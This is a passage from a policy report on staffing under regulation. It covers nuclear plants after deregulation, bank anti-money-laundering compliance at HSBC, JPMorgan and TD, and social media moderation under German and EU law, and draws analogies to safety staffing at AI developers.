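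Lighter oversight therefore probably did not cause the cuts between 1993 and 1998, though it may have contributed to those after 2000. The rule setting a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift remained in force throughout.

### The comparison between sold and unsold plants

Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies, most of them by 2002. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they kept any savings and bore the cost of any shutdown. Regulated utilities kept the other 55 reactors. The NRC applied the same federal safety rules to both groups, so researchers can compare them to study a change in economic pressure.

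Davis and Wolfram's draft includes a small comparison of staff. From the late 1990s to 2002, average employment fell by 18% at six sold plants and by about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities still owned. The utilities' figure is an estimate of what would have happened at the sold plants anyway, so the sales account for the difference:

(−18) − (−6.5) = −11.5 percentage points

At a plant with 800 staff, roughly the average in their data, 11.5% is 92 posts. The estimate is fragile because six plants are too few for a proper statistical test. The two economists also had to combine staff records from different federal surveys, because independent owners did not file the form that utilities used. A company with several plants could also move specialists from each site to a central office, which would lower each plant's count without removing the jobs. However, Goodnight counted head-office staff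 and still found fewer people at plants whose owners ran several sites.

For output, Davis and Wolfram had monthly records of every reactor from 1970 to 2009, more than 36,000 observations. A simplified version of their equation is:

output(i,t) = b × Sold(i,t) + c × Age(i,t) + r(i) + m(t) + error

Output is the electricity that reactor i produced in month t, as a percentage of what its original design allowed. Sold(i,t) is 1 after a sale and 0 before it, so b is the effect of the sale. The term r(i) covers a reactor's permanent features, as a(i) did in the earlier cost model, and m(t) covers anything that affected all reactors in the same month, such as a new NRC rule.

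Because m(t) absorbs all national changes, Davis and Wolfram do not have to separate regulation from other trends, as the Energy Information Administration's analysts had tried to do. But their method can measure only the effect of ownership and market pressure, so it does not estimate how many people the rules required.

Controlling only for month, Davis and Wolfram estimated that sold reactors produced 6.5 percentage points more of their design output. The estimate rose to 10.4 points when they also controlled for differences between individual reactors, because the sold reactors had performed worse than the others before the sales. The published version (Davis and Wolfram 2012) reports a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly from shorter outages. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirms the increase in output with additional years of data.

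The sold plants might have improved even without a sale. Ten reactors were out of service for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of them were later sold, so their recovery could look like an effect of the sale. Davis and Wolfram got similar results without these reactors. Whether a plant was sold also depended more on its location than on its prospects. Most sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, where states had opened their electricity markets, while two-thirds of the unsold ones were in the South.

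The gain in output also suggests that owners would want to keep workers who prevented lost production. By Davis and Wolfram's figures, a plant with two reactors and 2,000 megawatts of capacity earned about $120,000 for each extra hour of operation. The average nuclear worker cost about $103,000 a year in wages. A mechanic who prevented one hour of lost production a year would therefore earn the plant more than his wages, so the owner would have reason to keep him even without a safety rule. Owners presumably believed that the workers they cut each prevented less than an hour a year.

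### Safety after the sales

When the sales began, some policymakers feared that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes at sold and unsold reactors. Her measures included unplanned emergency shutdowns, fires, serious NRC enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. In a later summary, she reports that all four fell at sold plants relative to unsold ones, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

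Davis and Wolfram's draft reports a similar result for emergency shutdowns. Their best estimate was a decrease, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09), and they could rule out an increase of more than about 5%.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the claim that safety had improved. After they corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of earlier work on emergency shutdowns, the estimated safety benefit of selling a plant was much smaller. When they left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant. An effect that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that new owners made plants safer. Hausman replied to their criticisms in the same journal, in *Comment* (2019).

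The staffing question depends more on whether safety got worse than on whether it improved, and Lei and Tsai do not report that it got worse. But a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a small increase in danger. The comparison also measures the combined effect of everything that changed with the owner. Better management could have prevented more accidents than the loss of staff caused, so the people who left may have been useful.

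Hausman suspects that owners improved maintenance because an unsafe event could shut a reactor and stop its income. She stresses that this depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to shut a plant for good might skip repairs. AI developers often face the opposite incentive, because they lose sales while they wait for a safety test and may be able to keep selling a model with a known flaw. The nuclear plants' record is therefore poor evidence that an AI developer under financial pressure could cut safety staff without harm.

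### Whether the law had required the lost posts

Enforcement records are a better test than accident records of whether the law required the posts that plants cut. The law can require a post that does nothing for safety, such as a clerk who files reports that nobody reads. If an owner abolished that post, the NRC would penalize the owner, but accidents would not rise. A plant that stayed as safe as before may therefore have cut posts that the law required.

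Hausman found fewer serious enforcement actions at sold plants, even though the draft figures suggest that these plants cut more staff. The new owners therefore probably did not dismiss many people whom the rules still required. The evidence is indirect, because inspectors might miss some breaches and nobody has matched each plant's staff cuts to its penalties.

Automation can also reduce the number of staff a plant needs while its legal duties stay the same. The consultancy listed electronic document storage, online procedures and better scheduling software among the changes that let plants manage with fewer people. Suppose a rule required a plant to keep maintenance records, and the work took ten clerks in 1985 but only four in 1998. The law would still have caused the original hiring, so the later cut would not prove that the other six posts were unnecessary when the company created them.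 AI developers could automate their own documentation and testing in the same way, and a smaller team would not show that the law had never required a larger one.

Staff numbers can also fall simply because work has moved to contractors. Contractors' overall share was stable, but it had risen in engineering and radiation protection, mostly because the workload had grown.

Some harm may take years to appear or may be too rare to measure. A pipe that a smaller crew inspects less often can corrode for a decade before it leaks. The worst accidents are so rare that their probability could double without any sign of it in ten years of data. Hausman treats shutdowns and fires as signs of the risk of a catastrophe, but acknowledges that researchers cannot measure that risk directly.

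### Tired workers and the limits on working hours

A company can also cut jobs and have the remaining staff work longer. Peltier raised this possibility in POWER, asking whether plants had cut too far and pointing to a rise in fatigue incidents since 2000. A tired operator may make mistakes for years before one causes an accident, so the usual safety measures could miss the problem.

Long hours were a concern well before the cuts. In 1982 the NRC issued guidelines that limited shifts to 16 hours and called for at least eight hours of rest between them. The guidelines were not enforceable, according to Lochbaum's *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (2017). Many plants wrote similar limits into their own operating specifications, but managers could waive them. In 2000 some plants issued more than 7,500 waivers, and about a third of plants issued over 1,000 a year. In 1999 the Union of Concerned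 Scientists reported that workers at one Midwestern plant had logged more than 50,000 hours of overtime in a year, equal to the normal hours of about 24 full-time employees.

Barry Quigley, a nuclear plant worker, petitioned the NRC for binding limits on work hours in September 1999. The agency adopted them in March 2008, and they took effect in October 2009. Many plants' specifications already included the weekly maximum of 72 hours, and the new rules mainly added longer breaks and guaranteed days off. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average two and a half days off a week while the reactor is running.

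Managers across all US plants granted 3,800 waivers in 2010 and only 338 in 2015. These totals do not show whether plants hired more people, planned shifts better or gave more work to contractors.

The rule created some need for staff, which the NRC expected to be small. The NRC's *Subpart I*, part of its cost analysis, assumes that each site would need half a full-time employee to draw up schedules, and that each facility would need about 250 hours a year of supervisors' and clerks' time to monitor working hours. The agency studied sample schedules from the industry and expected plants to manage the new days off in normal operation without extra workers. During refuelling and other outages, it expected some plants to hire temporary contractors to cover hours that operators and radiation specialists could no longer work.

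These are forecasts, and actual hiring may have differed. If they were roughly right, the rule barely changed the number of permanent employees, even though it protected workers from exhaustion. The scheduler's half-post serves both compliance and safety, because better schedules keep exhausted people off shift. Before the rule, a plant could lawfully leave that work undone, so the lack of a legal requirement for a post did not prove that the plant could safely do without it.

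An AI developer could likewise cut its testers and make the rest work longer before each release. Its staff count would then understate the labour that testing takes.

### NRC reforms in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations within 18 months. Longstreth and colleagues report that the order also called for a less burdensome Reactor Oversight Process and for cuts to much of the NRC's own staff. The agency has since begun more than 25 rule changes. In March 2026 it completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors, and in July it proposed a broad revision of its rules on licensing, safety oversight and site selection.

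Most of these changes concern new reactors or the agency's own organisation, so any effect on staffing at existing plants is likely to be indirect. Lighter oversight could reduce the time plant employees spend preparing for inspections and answering the NRC's questions. Owners might then cut posts or move people to maintenance. The order's deadline is November 2026, and owners will need time to respond, so staffing figures from before 2027 are unlikely to show which they chose.

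## Compliance departments at large banks after 2008

Nuclear plant owners cut staff in the 1990s while most safety rules stayed in force. Large banks, by contrast, hired thousands of people to control risk and satisfy regulators after the 2008 financial crisis, even as they cut their total workforce. According to the finance magazine Euromoney, HSBC's staff fell from around 300,000 in 2011 to about 235,000 in 2017, while its compliance staff rose from 1,200 in 2012 to 8,300. Company growth cannot explain this increase, because HSBC was shrinking.

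Much of the hiring was to prevent money laundering, in which criminals pass their proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide the source. The Bank Secrecy Act requires every US bank to run a programme against it. This requirement predates most of the hiring, so the banks' records can help show whether companies hire when a law requires the work or only when regulators punish them for neglecting it.

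### How banks divide control work

JPMorgan Chase's December 2014 report, *How We Do Business*, describes a common arrangement. The staff who lend, trade and open accounts are responsible for the risks they take. Control officers work alongside them and report to both the head of their business and the bank's chief control officer. Separate risk, finance, compliance and legal departments set policy for the whole bank and oversee the businesses. Internal auditors, who are independent of all these groups, test whether the controls work.

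When a jewellery dealer wants to open an account, a banker collects documents about the business. Compliance staff decide which documents the bank needs and check a sample of files. An auditor later examines whether those checks catch missing documents.

Compliance work is spread across the bank, so a count of the compliance department leaves out most of the people who do it. JPMorgan expected to have about 3,150 people in that department at the end of 2014. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote in his letter to shareholders earlier that year that 8,000 employees would work solely on preventing money laundering. Even if everyone in the compliance department had done only that, almost 5,000 of the 8,000 would have worked in other parts of the bank.

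The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have internal controls, a person in charge of compliance, staff training, independent audits and checks on customers, but it sets no minimum number of staff. A bank can still break the law by employing too few people. The *HSBC Assessment* by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, found that HSBC's US bank had failed to employ "a reasonably sufficient number of qualified personnel". Without a set minimum like the one for licensed operators on a nuclear plant's shift, a bank may learn that it has too few analysts only when a regulator objects.

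### HSBC before and after its 2012 settlement

In January 2010, HSBC Bank USA had 92 full-time employees and 25 consultants working to prevent money laundering. By May 2012 it had about 880 employees and 267 consultants. Both counts appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, part of a $1.9 billion settlement in December 2012. Prosecutors agreed to suspend criminal charges for five years while an outside monitor checked the bank's progress.

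The US bank's staff therefore grew almost tenfold before the settlement. HSBC said it had raised its spending on this work "voluntarily", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That description is hard to accept, because two US regulators had issued binding orders to HSBC in October 2010. The count of 880 came at most 19 months after those orders. Some of the hiring may have happened earlier in 2010, when managers probably knew the orders were coming. HSBC also had a reason to hire before it settled, since prosecutors cited its improvements among their grounds for suspending the charges.

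In 2003, US regulators had already ordered HSBC to improve its oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *HSBC to Pay Record $1.9 Billion U.S. Fine to Settle Money Laundering* (2012). Seven years later, its US bank still had only 92 employees on the work. A criminal case followed the orders of 2010, and the threat of prosecution may explain why HSBC responded so differently to those orders.

Worldwide figures are less reliable. The trade publication Private Banker International reported after the settlement that HSBC planned to have more than 5,000 compliance staff, about 2% of its workforce. Comsure's *HSBC Boosts Compliance by Hiring 100 Compliance Officers a Week*, which summarises a report in The Times, gives 2,000 for September 2013 and 6,600 for what appears to be November 2014. The worldwide counts are hard to reconcile with the US figures. If HSBC had only 1,200 compliance staff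 worldwide in 2012, and about 880 worked on preventing money laundering in the United States, 320 would have remained for everything else. The worldwide total probably used a narrower definition of compliance staff. HSBC also reorganised its compliance work in these years, which may have moved existing employees into the later totals.

The settlement still probably caused much of the worldwide growth. HSBC had committed to meet at least US anti-money-laundering standards in every country where it operated. It kept spending on compliance while seeking about $6 billion in annual savings by the end of 2017, according to HSBC's *Strategic Report 2016*. The 8,300 figure is from the last year of the five-year agreement, so it does not show whether HSBC kept these employees once prosecutors had less power over it.

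Some of the new staff's work was temporary. By the end of 2012 HSBC's US bank planned to clear a backlog of 155,554 customer files that needed correcting. Other changes reduced risk more directly. The US bank installed a system that monitored every wire transfer, and it ended 109 relationships with other banks because it considered them too risky. Analysts do joint work when their findings lead the bank to drop a client.

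### JPMorgan from 2012 to 2014

JPMorgan counted far more people, partly because it used a broader category. JPMorgan Chase's *Dear Fellow Shareholders*, Dimon's letter about 2015, puts the bank's control staff at 24,000 in 2011 and 43,000 about four years later. Annual spending on controls rose from $6 billion to about $9 billion. Spending per person therefore fell from $250,000 to roughly $210,000, perhaps because many of the new employees were junior reviewers.

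Most of the increase came between 2012 and 2014, when JPMorgan Chase added more than 16,000 people to its control work. Its compliance department more than doubled in those three years but accounted for only about 1,700 of the added staff. The bank's total staff fell from 258,753 to 251,196 between 2012 and 2013, according to its *Financial Highlights*.

No single law or order explains this hiring at JPMorgan Chase. The bank's list of its recent troubles includes faulty mortgage foreclosures, failures to comply with money-laundering law and the "London Whale" affair, in which its investment office lost money on trades. A bank that has lost money on bad trades has a commercial reason to hire risk managers, whatever its regulators require. In 2013 JPMorgan set up 24 programmes to deal with control problems. According to its annual report, regulators identified some of these problems and the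 bank's own reviews found others.

New rules also created work. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, led to 398 rules by Dimon's count. In his letter about 2013 he listed the people assigned to some of the new requirements:

| Requirement | People assigned |
|---|---|
| Derivatives rules | More than 700 |
| Annual test of whether the bank could survive a severe recession | About 500 |
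| Plans for closing the bank safely if it fails | About 500 |
| Rules on holding enough cash and easily sold assets | About 400 |
| Volcker Rule, which limits certain kinds of trading by banks | More than 300 |

Dimon also wrote that the closure plans took more than a million hours a year. At 2,000 hours per employee, that is the work of about 500 people, which matches the table. The five groups total about 2,400 people, though some employees may have worked on several requirements. These numbers are good evidence that detailed rules create jobs even before anyone breaks them. Still, the bank assigned over three times as many people to preventing money laundering, an older duty that it had already got into trouble over.

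Some of these people already worked at the bank. Dimon guessed that it had reassigned perhaps 20–30% of its control staff to the new rules, so the growth in headcount understates the growth in compliance work. JPMorgan also had a motive to report large numbers, because Dimon hoped, in the letter about 2015, that regulators would take the bank's "extraordinary effort" into account when it made mistakes.

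### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, among other charges. It had about 27,000 employees and agreed to pay more than $3 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The best evidence on its staffing concerns budgets rather than headcounts, so the case shows how little a bank may spend on compliance while the legal duty is already in force, but not how many people a bank hires after a guilty plea.

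From January 2014 to October 2023, the period the charges cover, executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although its profits had risen by about 26%. In 2019 the group's head of anti-money-laundering wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend". In 2020 an employee complained that hiring a programmer to improve the monitoring system would cost too much. This is the prosecutors' account, but the guilty pleas make it more credible than an untested accusation.

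Regulators fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 over earlier failures. In 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told it to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Managers began a project to do so but suspended it in October 2016 for lack of resources. They revived it briefly in 2017, then suspended it again, partly because of the cost. Each year from 2017 to 2019, the bank told the OCC that the new checks were in development, but it never introduced them.

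TD's compliance programme had a qualified officer in charge, written policies and some working controls, but between January 2018 and April 2024 its automated monitoring system left out 92% of transactions. When the bank began to monitor Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it added the payments to two existing checks, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so Zelle payments could hardly ever trigger them. The bank nevertheless told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle.

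### Statute or enforcement

The Bank Secrecy Act led HSBC and TD to hire some compliance staff, since both banks had a programme and people to run it, but not enough. HSBC greatly increased its compliance staff around the time of the 2010 orders and the criminal case that followed. TD's 2013 fine had no comparable effect, perhaps because it was little more than 1% of what the bank later paid. The size and likelihood of the penalty seem to have affected hiring more than the legal duty itself.

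| Bank and measure | Before | After | Legal trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC Bank USA, staff working against money laundering | 92 in January 2010 | About 880 in May 2012 | Regulators' orders, October 2010 | At most 19 months |
| HSBC worldwide, compliance staff | 1,200 in 2012 | 8,300 in 2017 | Settlement, December 2012 | Most growth probably within two years |
| JPMorgan, all control staff | 24,000 in 2011 | 43,000 by about the end of 2015 | Dodd-Frank rules and several enforcement cases | Unclear, because the triggers overlapped |
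| TD Bank, US spending against money laundering | 2018 financial year | Lower in the 2021 financial year | Fine in 2013 and OCC instruction in 2015 | No adequate response for years |

Punishing one bank does not necessarily lead another to hire more compliance staff. In February 2018 a US bank other than TD settled a case in which prosecutors objected, among other things, that it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. A senior TD official told colleagues that TD always compared itself with banks in such cases and did a lot of this testing, but TD had largely stopped by then. Between 2018 and 2022 it did this testing on only one of its roughly 40 US checks.

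These cases probably understate the statute's effect. Prosecutors charge banks that neglected their duties, so a bank that hired enough analysts as soon as the law required them would not appear among these cases. Three banks are also too few to separate the effect of rules from that of enforcement statistically. Doing so would require data on compliance labour across the economy.

In his letter about 2015, Dimon expected regulators to raise standards frequently through enforcement actions rather than new rules. That blurs the distinction between the two, because if a settlement shows every bank that "adequate" now means more than it did, it has in effect changed the rule.

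### Defensive reporting

A bank's monitoring software compares payments with a set of patterns and raises an alert when a payment matches one. An analyst then decides whether the payment is suspicious enough for the bank to file a suspicious activity report with the government. Defensive reporting means filing such a report mainly to protect the bank from later blame, even when the analyst sees little sign of a crime.

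The incentive is easy to express. Let c be the cost of preparing a report, F the penalty for leaving one out, and p the chance that the customer is a criminal and the authorities later punish the bank for the omission. Filing is cheaper for the bank when

p × F > c

If a report costs $200 to prepare and the penalty for failing to report a criminal is $10 million (both figures are invented), the bank should file whenever the chance that a customer is a criminal is above 1 in 50,000. Almost every customer it reports at that threshold will be innocent. Doubling the penalty halves the threshold, so the bank needs more analysts to file more reports even if the number of criminals stays the same. Investigators may then find it harder to pick out the reports that matter.

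By contrast, TD's managers removed at least nine checks and added none, largely to save the cost of reviewing alerts. They apparently either thought a serious penalty was unlikely or gave more weight to the current year's budget. Defensive reporting is therefore more likely at a bank that expects strict enforcement.

JPMorgan filed 180,000 suspicious activity reports in 2015, and Dimon estimated that the industry filed millions a year. Its staff reviewed about 55,000 flagged transactions a month, and the bank stopped doing business with 18,000 customers that year, or one for every ten reports. That ratio is a poor measure of the reports' usefulness, because several reports can concern the same customer and a report can help the police even if the account stays open. A better measure would be how many reports investigators used and how many cases those reports advanced.

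Defenders of the system can reply that reports support investigations months or years after a bank files them. A payment that looks harmless on its own may reveal a network once the police compare reports from several banks. US law describes reports of large cash payments as "highly useful" in criminal investigations, although this reflects lawmakers' judgement rather than a measurement.

TD's failures lend the reply some support. A money launderer named Da Ying Sze moved more than $470 million through the bank, often by depositing cash in person. TD filed over 500 cash reports on his transactions that did not name him as the person making them. An investigator who searched those reports for his name would have missed more than $400 million. Naming him would have made the reports far more useful without increasing their number. In another case, a network posing as jewellery dealers moved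 nearly $120 million before TD filed a suspicious activity report on it, which the bank did only after police alerted it. Better-trained staff might have helped investigators much sooner.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Banks work under much closer supervision than AI developers. JPMorgan faced more than 750 requirements, involving 21 regulators, on capital alone (the money a bank must have available to absorb losses). Government examiners work inside the largest US banks all year, and decades of fines give managers some idea of what neglect can cost. The laws governing AI developers are new and have little enforcement history. If HSBC and TD underspent on compliance despite such close supervision, a new AI law may lead to little hiring until a regulator imposes a serious penalty.

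AI developers may also have stronger reasons than banks to employ safety staff without being required to. A money launderer is a paying customer, and his crimes may cost the bank nothing unless the authorities find out. But if a model breaks into another company's computers, its developer can lose customers immediately. AI developers could therefore already employ more safety staff than these banks employed compliance staff before the rules tightened, in which case new legal obligations would lead to fewer additional posts.

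TD's Zelle checks have a close parallel in AI testing. A developer could run every dangerous-capability test that a law requires but set the threshold for action so high that no current model could reach it. The testers would be doing only compliance work, no matter how complete their records were.

HSBC's record also suggests caution about when to measure an AI law's effect on safety staff. A researcher who compared staff numbers shortly before and after the law took effect might find no change and conclude that the law had no effect. The hiring could come years later, after the first large fine, and the researcher might then attribute it to the scandal that led to the fine.

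## Content moderation staff at social media companies

On 31 October 2017, Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company would double the number of people working on safety and security, from 10,000 to 20,000, by the end of 2018. A German law that could fine social media companies for failing to remove illegal posts had taken effect thirty days earlier, but the senators had questioned Stretch about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Facebook therefore made its promise while facing both a new law in Germany and a scandal in the United States, unlike HSBC, which did most of its hiring after regulators and prosecutors acted against it.

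Many of these workers were content moderators, who look at posts and decide whether to remove them. Unlike the work of testing an AI model, their workload rises with the number of users. But since 2023 EU law has required the largest platforms to regularly publish figures on their moderators, and no such record exists for nuclear plants or banks.

### Facebook's promise to double its safety staff

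The scandal over Russian activity on Facebook explains the timing of the company's promise to add 10,000 security workers better than the German law does. Facebook had just admitted that as many as 126 million US users had received material from Russian operators, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Facebook to Throw 10,000 More Workers at Security Issues* (2017). An earlier plan to hire 3,000 moderators also followed public criticism, in that case over violent live videos, CIO Dive reported.

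The German law carried a maximum fine of €50 million. Facebook's revenue in the third quarter of 2017 was $10.3 billion, so the maximum fine was about half a day's revenue. The law may well have led the company to hire German-speaking moderators, but it is an unlikely reason to add 10,000 people worldwide.

Company growth explains part of the increase. Facebook's revenue had risen 47% in a year, and a safety team growing at the same rate would have reached about 14,700 people a year later. Facebook also had a commercial motive. According to Ottawa Business Journal, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that removing fake news, hate speech and bullying was good for business because users did not want to see them. Facebook made nearly all its money from advertising, so it would have lost income if users had left.

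The Independent noted that the 20,000 included contract workers. The 10,000 also included people on other companies' payrolls, so that figure does not show that about half of Facebook's own 20,658 employees in mid-2017 worked on safety. In early 2018 Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, described the group as content reviewers, technical staff and subject experts, according to IBTimes UK's *Sheryl Sandberg admits Facebook has not done enough*.

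Contract moderators were cheap by the standards of a technology company. In 2019 Facebook set their minimum pay in US cities at roughly $18 to $22 an hour. At $20 an hour, 10,000 full-time moderators would cost about $400 million a year in wages, or 1% of Facebook's 2017 revenue. Engineers and investigators would have cost more. Doubling its alignment researchers would cost an AI developer much more per person, so Facebook's willingness to hire is weak evidence of what AI developers would do after a scandal.

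Sandberg (2018) told the Senate in September 2018 that the spending was a long-term investment because "security is never a finished job". Three years later, Facebook put its total spending on safety and security at $13 billion, according to GigaLaw's *Facebook says it invested $13 billion to address safety, security, misinformation*. This suggests the effort outlasted the original scandal, but the total does not show how many staff worked on it.

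### What Germany's law changed

Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to remove illegal content such as hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested whether hateful tweets in German were more likely to disappear than those in other languages. They sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, paid native speakers to label them, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets remained online, and removal was no more common in German than in languages without a comparable law.

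The law may still have created jobs, since Twitter could have hired people to handle complaints without removing more hate speech. The fines that Tonneau and colleagues cite would have encouraged such hiring, because they penalized failures of procedure rather than the number of illegal posts left online. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for underreporting complaints, and Telegram about €5 million in 2022 for lacking a way to report illegal content and a legal agent in Germany.

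Tonneau and colleagues also simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how likely they are to be hateful and how many people engage with them, and moderators check the highest-ranked tweets first. They estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful German-language tweets would cost about $21 million a year. This is less than half the maximum fine, and they conclude that such fines are large enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them.

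Like banks' suspicious activity reports, moderation saves money only if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of the work. The maximum German fine was worth about $53 million in 2022. If Twitter risked at most one such fine a year, moderation at this level would have saved it money only if the chance of that fine was above 40%. The fines against Facebook and Telegram gave managers little reason to expect a chance close to that.

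### The layoffs and the Digital Services Act

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Tonneau and colleagues note that the previous moderation team stayed in place for only about a month. Meta, which owns Facebook, and other technology companies also cut thousands of jobs in late 2022 and 2023. In the same period, the EU was bringing in its Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

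Article 41 of the Act requires each of these platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations. The function must have at least one compliance officer and enough authority and resources to check that the company obeys the Act, and the head of the function must report directly to the company's management body. The article sets no higher minimum for staff, so a company could meet the requirement with a small group of lawyers and auditors who don't review posts.

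The same platforms must also report on their moderators' qualifications and languages at least every six months, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template that covers internal and external moderators, according to Maynard, who runs a public dashboard of the results. A platform with no Polish-speaking moderators has to disclose that, but the reporting duty does not require it to hire any.

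The Act can also affect staffing indirectly, because platforms must assess the risks their services create and take measures against them. X (2025) described its measures as "proportional to X's capacity". If regulators accepted that standard, a company could cut its moderators and then argue that it had less capacity to act.

Platforms published their first reports in October and November 2023, about a year after Musk took over Twitter. The reports therefore cover only the moderators who remained after the first layoffs and do not show how many had left.

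### Moderator numbers from 2023 to 2026

TikTok's EU figures show the clearest change. It had 6,287 moderators in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a fall of 41% in two years, although this was 64 more than in the previous six months (Social Media Today, 2026). The number of users rose throughout, as *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (Mobile Marketing Reads, 2026) shows for the period to the end of 2025.

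| Period | TikTok's EU moderators | Monthly EU users | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9 million | About 21,600 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | About 48,400 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | About 50,600 |

Automation is a more likely explanation for the fall than the switch to the common template, although the switch could explain some of it. In the first half of 2026, software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review. Social Media Today had already mentioned lower staff costs in its coverage of TikTok's report for the first half of 2025, before the template applied.

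TikTok also changed its mix of languages in the first half of 2024, reducing its English, French and German moderators and adding moderators who were not assigned to a specific language. These moderators might review videos without speech, for example, but they are little help in judging whether a comment in Slovak is insulting.

X cut its moderators by almost 20% between its first and second transparency reports, and the number of EU languages they covered fell from 11 to seven, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 lists 1,275 moderators, who covered posts worldwide. English was the main language of 1,117 of them. X had very few moderators for the other EU languages relative to the number of users in the countries where people speak them.

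| Country | X's monthly users, 2024 | Moderators whose main language is the country's |
|---|---|---|
| France | 20.1 million | 67 |
| Germany | 17.0 million | 69 |
| Spain | 16.1 million | 15 |
| Poland | 9.1 million | 0 |
| Netherlands | 8.4 million | 0 |
| Italy | 8.2 million | 1 |

One other moderator spoke Polish as a second language. X also reported that 422 moderators had been in their current role for less than a year, so it was still hiring or reassigning people after the cut. Its total does not show how many left and how many joined.

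The common template has not made the language figures reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators with no particular language and did not explain what they did. X listed more English speakers than it had moderators. A person who speaks three languages can appear three times, so the language figures do not add up to a headcount. If a platform's Greek total falls and its English total rises, the platform may have replaced staff or recorded the same people differently.

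The reports also leave out most of the people who do the Act's compliance work. In the second half of 2025, the eight platforms sent about 630 million statements of reasons for moderation decisions to the EU's public database. Software can produce most of these, but engineers have to build and maintain it. Lawyers and risk specialists prepare the yearly risk assessments and audits. A platform could have hired hundreds of these people while cutting moderators, and the published counts would show only the cuts.

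### Whether the cuts would have been deeper without the Act

TikTok and X both made large cuts to their moderation staff after the Act applied to them, despite having to publish moderator numbers. TikTok did so while it gained tens of millions of users. A similar duty for AI developers would replace rough estimates, such as Olson's 373 safety staff, with official figures, but TikTok's record suggests that disclosure alone would not protect safety jobs.

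The cuts might still have been deeper without the Act. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that YouTube, Meta and TikTok have moderators for nearly all the EU's official languages. A company has little commercial reason to employ moderators for a language with few speakers, so the duty to publish the number of moderators for each language may have saved some of these jobs. In October 2024, when TikTok reported its 6,354 EU moderators, it was cutting hundreds of jobs in Malaysia as it moved to automated moderation. The Act may have delayed similar cuts in Europe, though TikTok may just have started with a different office. There is much stronger evidence that the Act failed to protect total numbers than that it protected moderators for small languages.

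Researchers could test the Act's effect by comparing the percentage change in moderators per post for EU languages with the change for other languages, much as Davis and Wolfram compared sold and unsold nuclear plants. As an invented example, suppose a platform cut its Polish moderators by 10% and its Turkish moderators by 40%, while the number of posts in each language stayed the same. The difference of 30 percentage points would be an estimate of how much the Act had protected moderation of Polish posts.

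The estimate would be right only if staffing for the two languages would otherwise have changed in the same way, and there are reasons to doubt this. *Language Disparities* found that YouTube had more moderators for most EU languages than for English, relative to the amount of content. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of English's level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. But platforms also earn less in some of the countries where people speak these languages. *Inequalities and content moderation* links weak moderation in Africa to companies seeing its markets as marginal for profit. A platform that needs to save money may cut those moderators first, whatever EU law requires.

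Automation could distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Tonneau and colleagues found that software was especially poor at detecting hate in non-European languages. A company that replaced moderators where software worked best would cut more of them in Europe, and the Act could appear to have reduced moderation jobs there even if it had helped to preserve them.

Polish or Greek would be better test cases than Spanish or Portuguese, because Meta also uses its Spanish and Portuguese moderators for posts from outside the EU. Japanese or Korean would be a good comparison group, because their speakers live in rich advertising markets where the Act does not apply. But the platforms do not have to publish moderator numbers for those languages, and no comparable EU counts exist from before the Act. Existing reports can therefore show which languages have few moderators, but not how much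 the Act changed the number of moderators.

### Enforcement decisions in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission came closest to acting on staffing in May 2024, when it asked X for internal documents about its moderation resources after the cut of almost 20%. The request was part of an investigation begun in December 2023. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, but the fine was for breaching transparency duties. A separate inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open in spring 2026.

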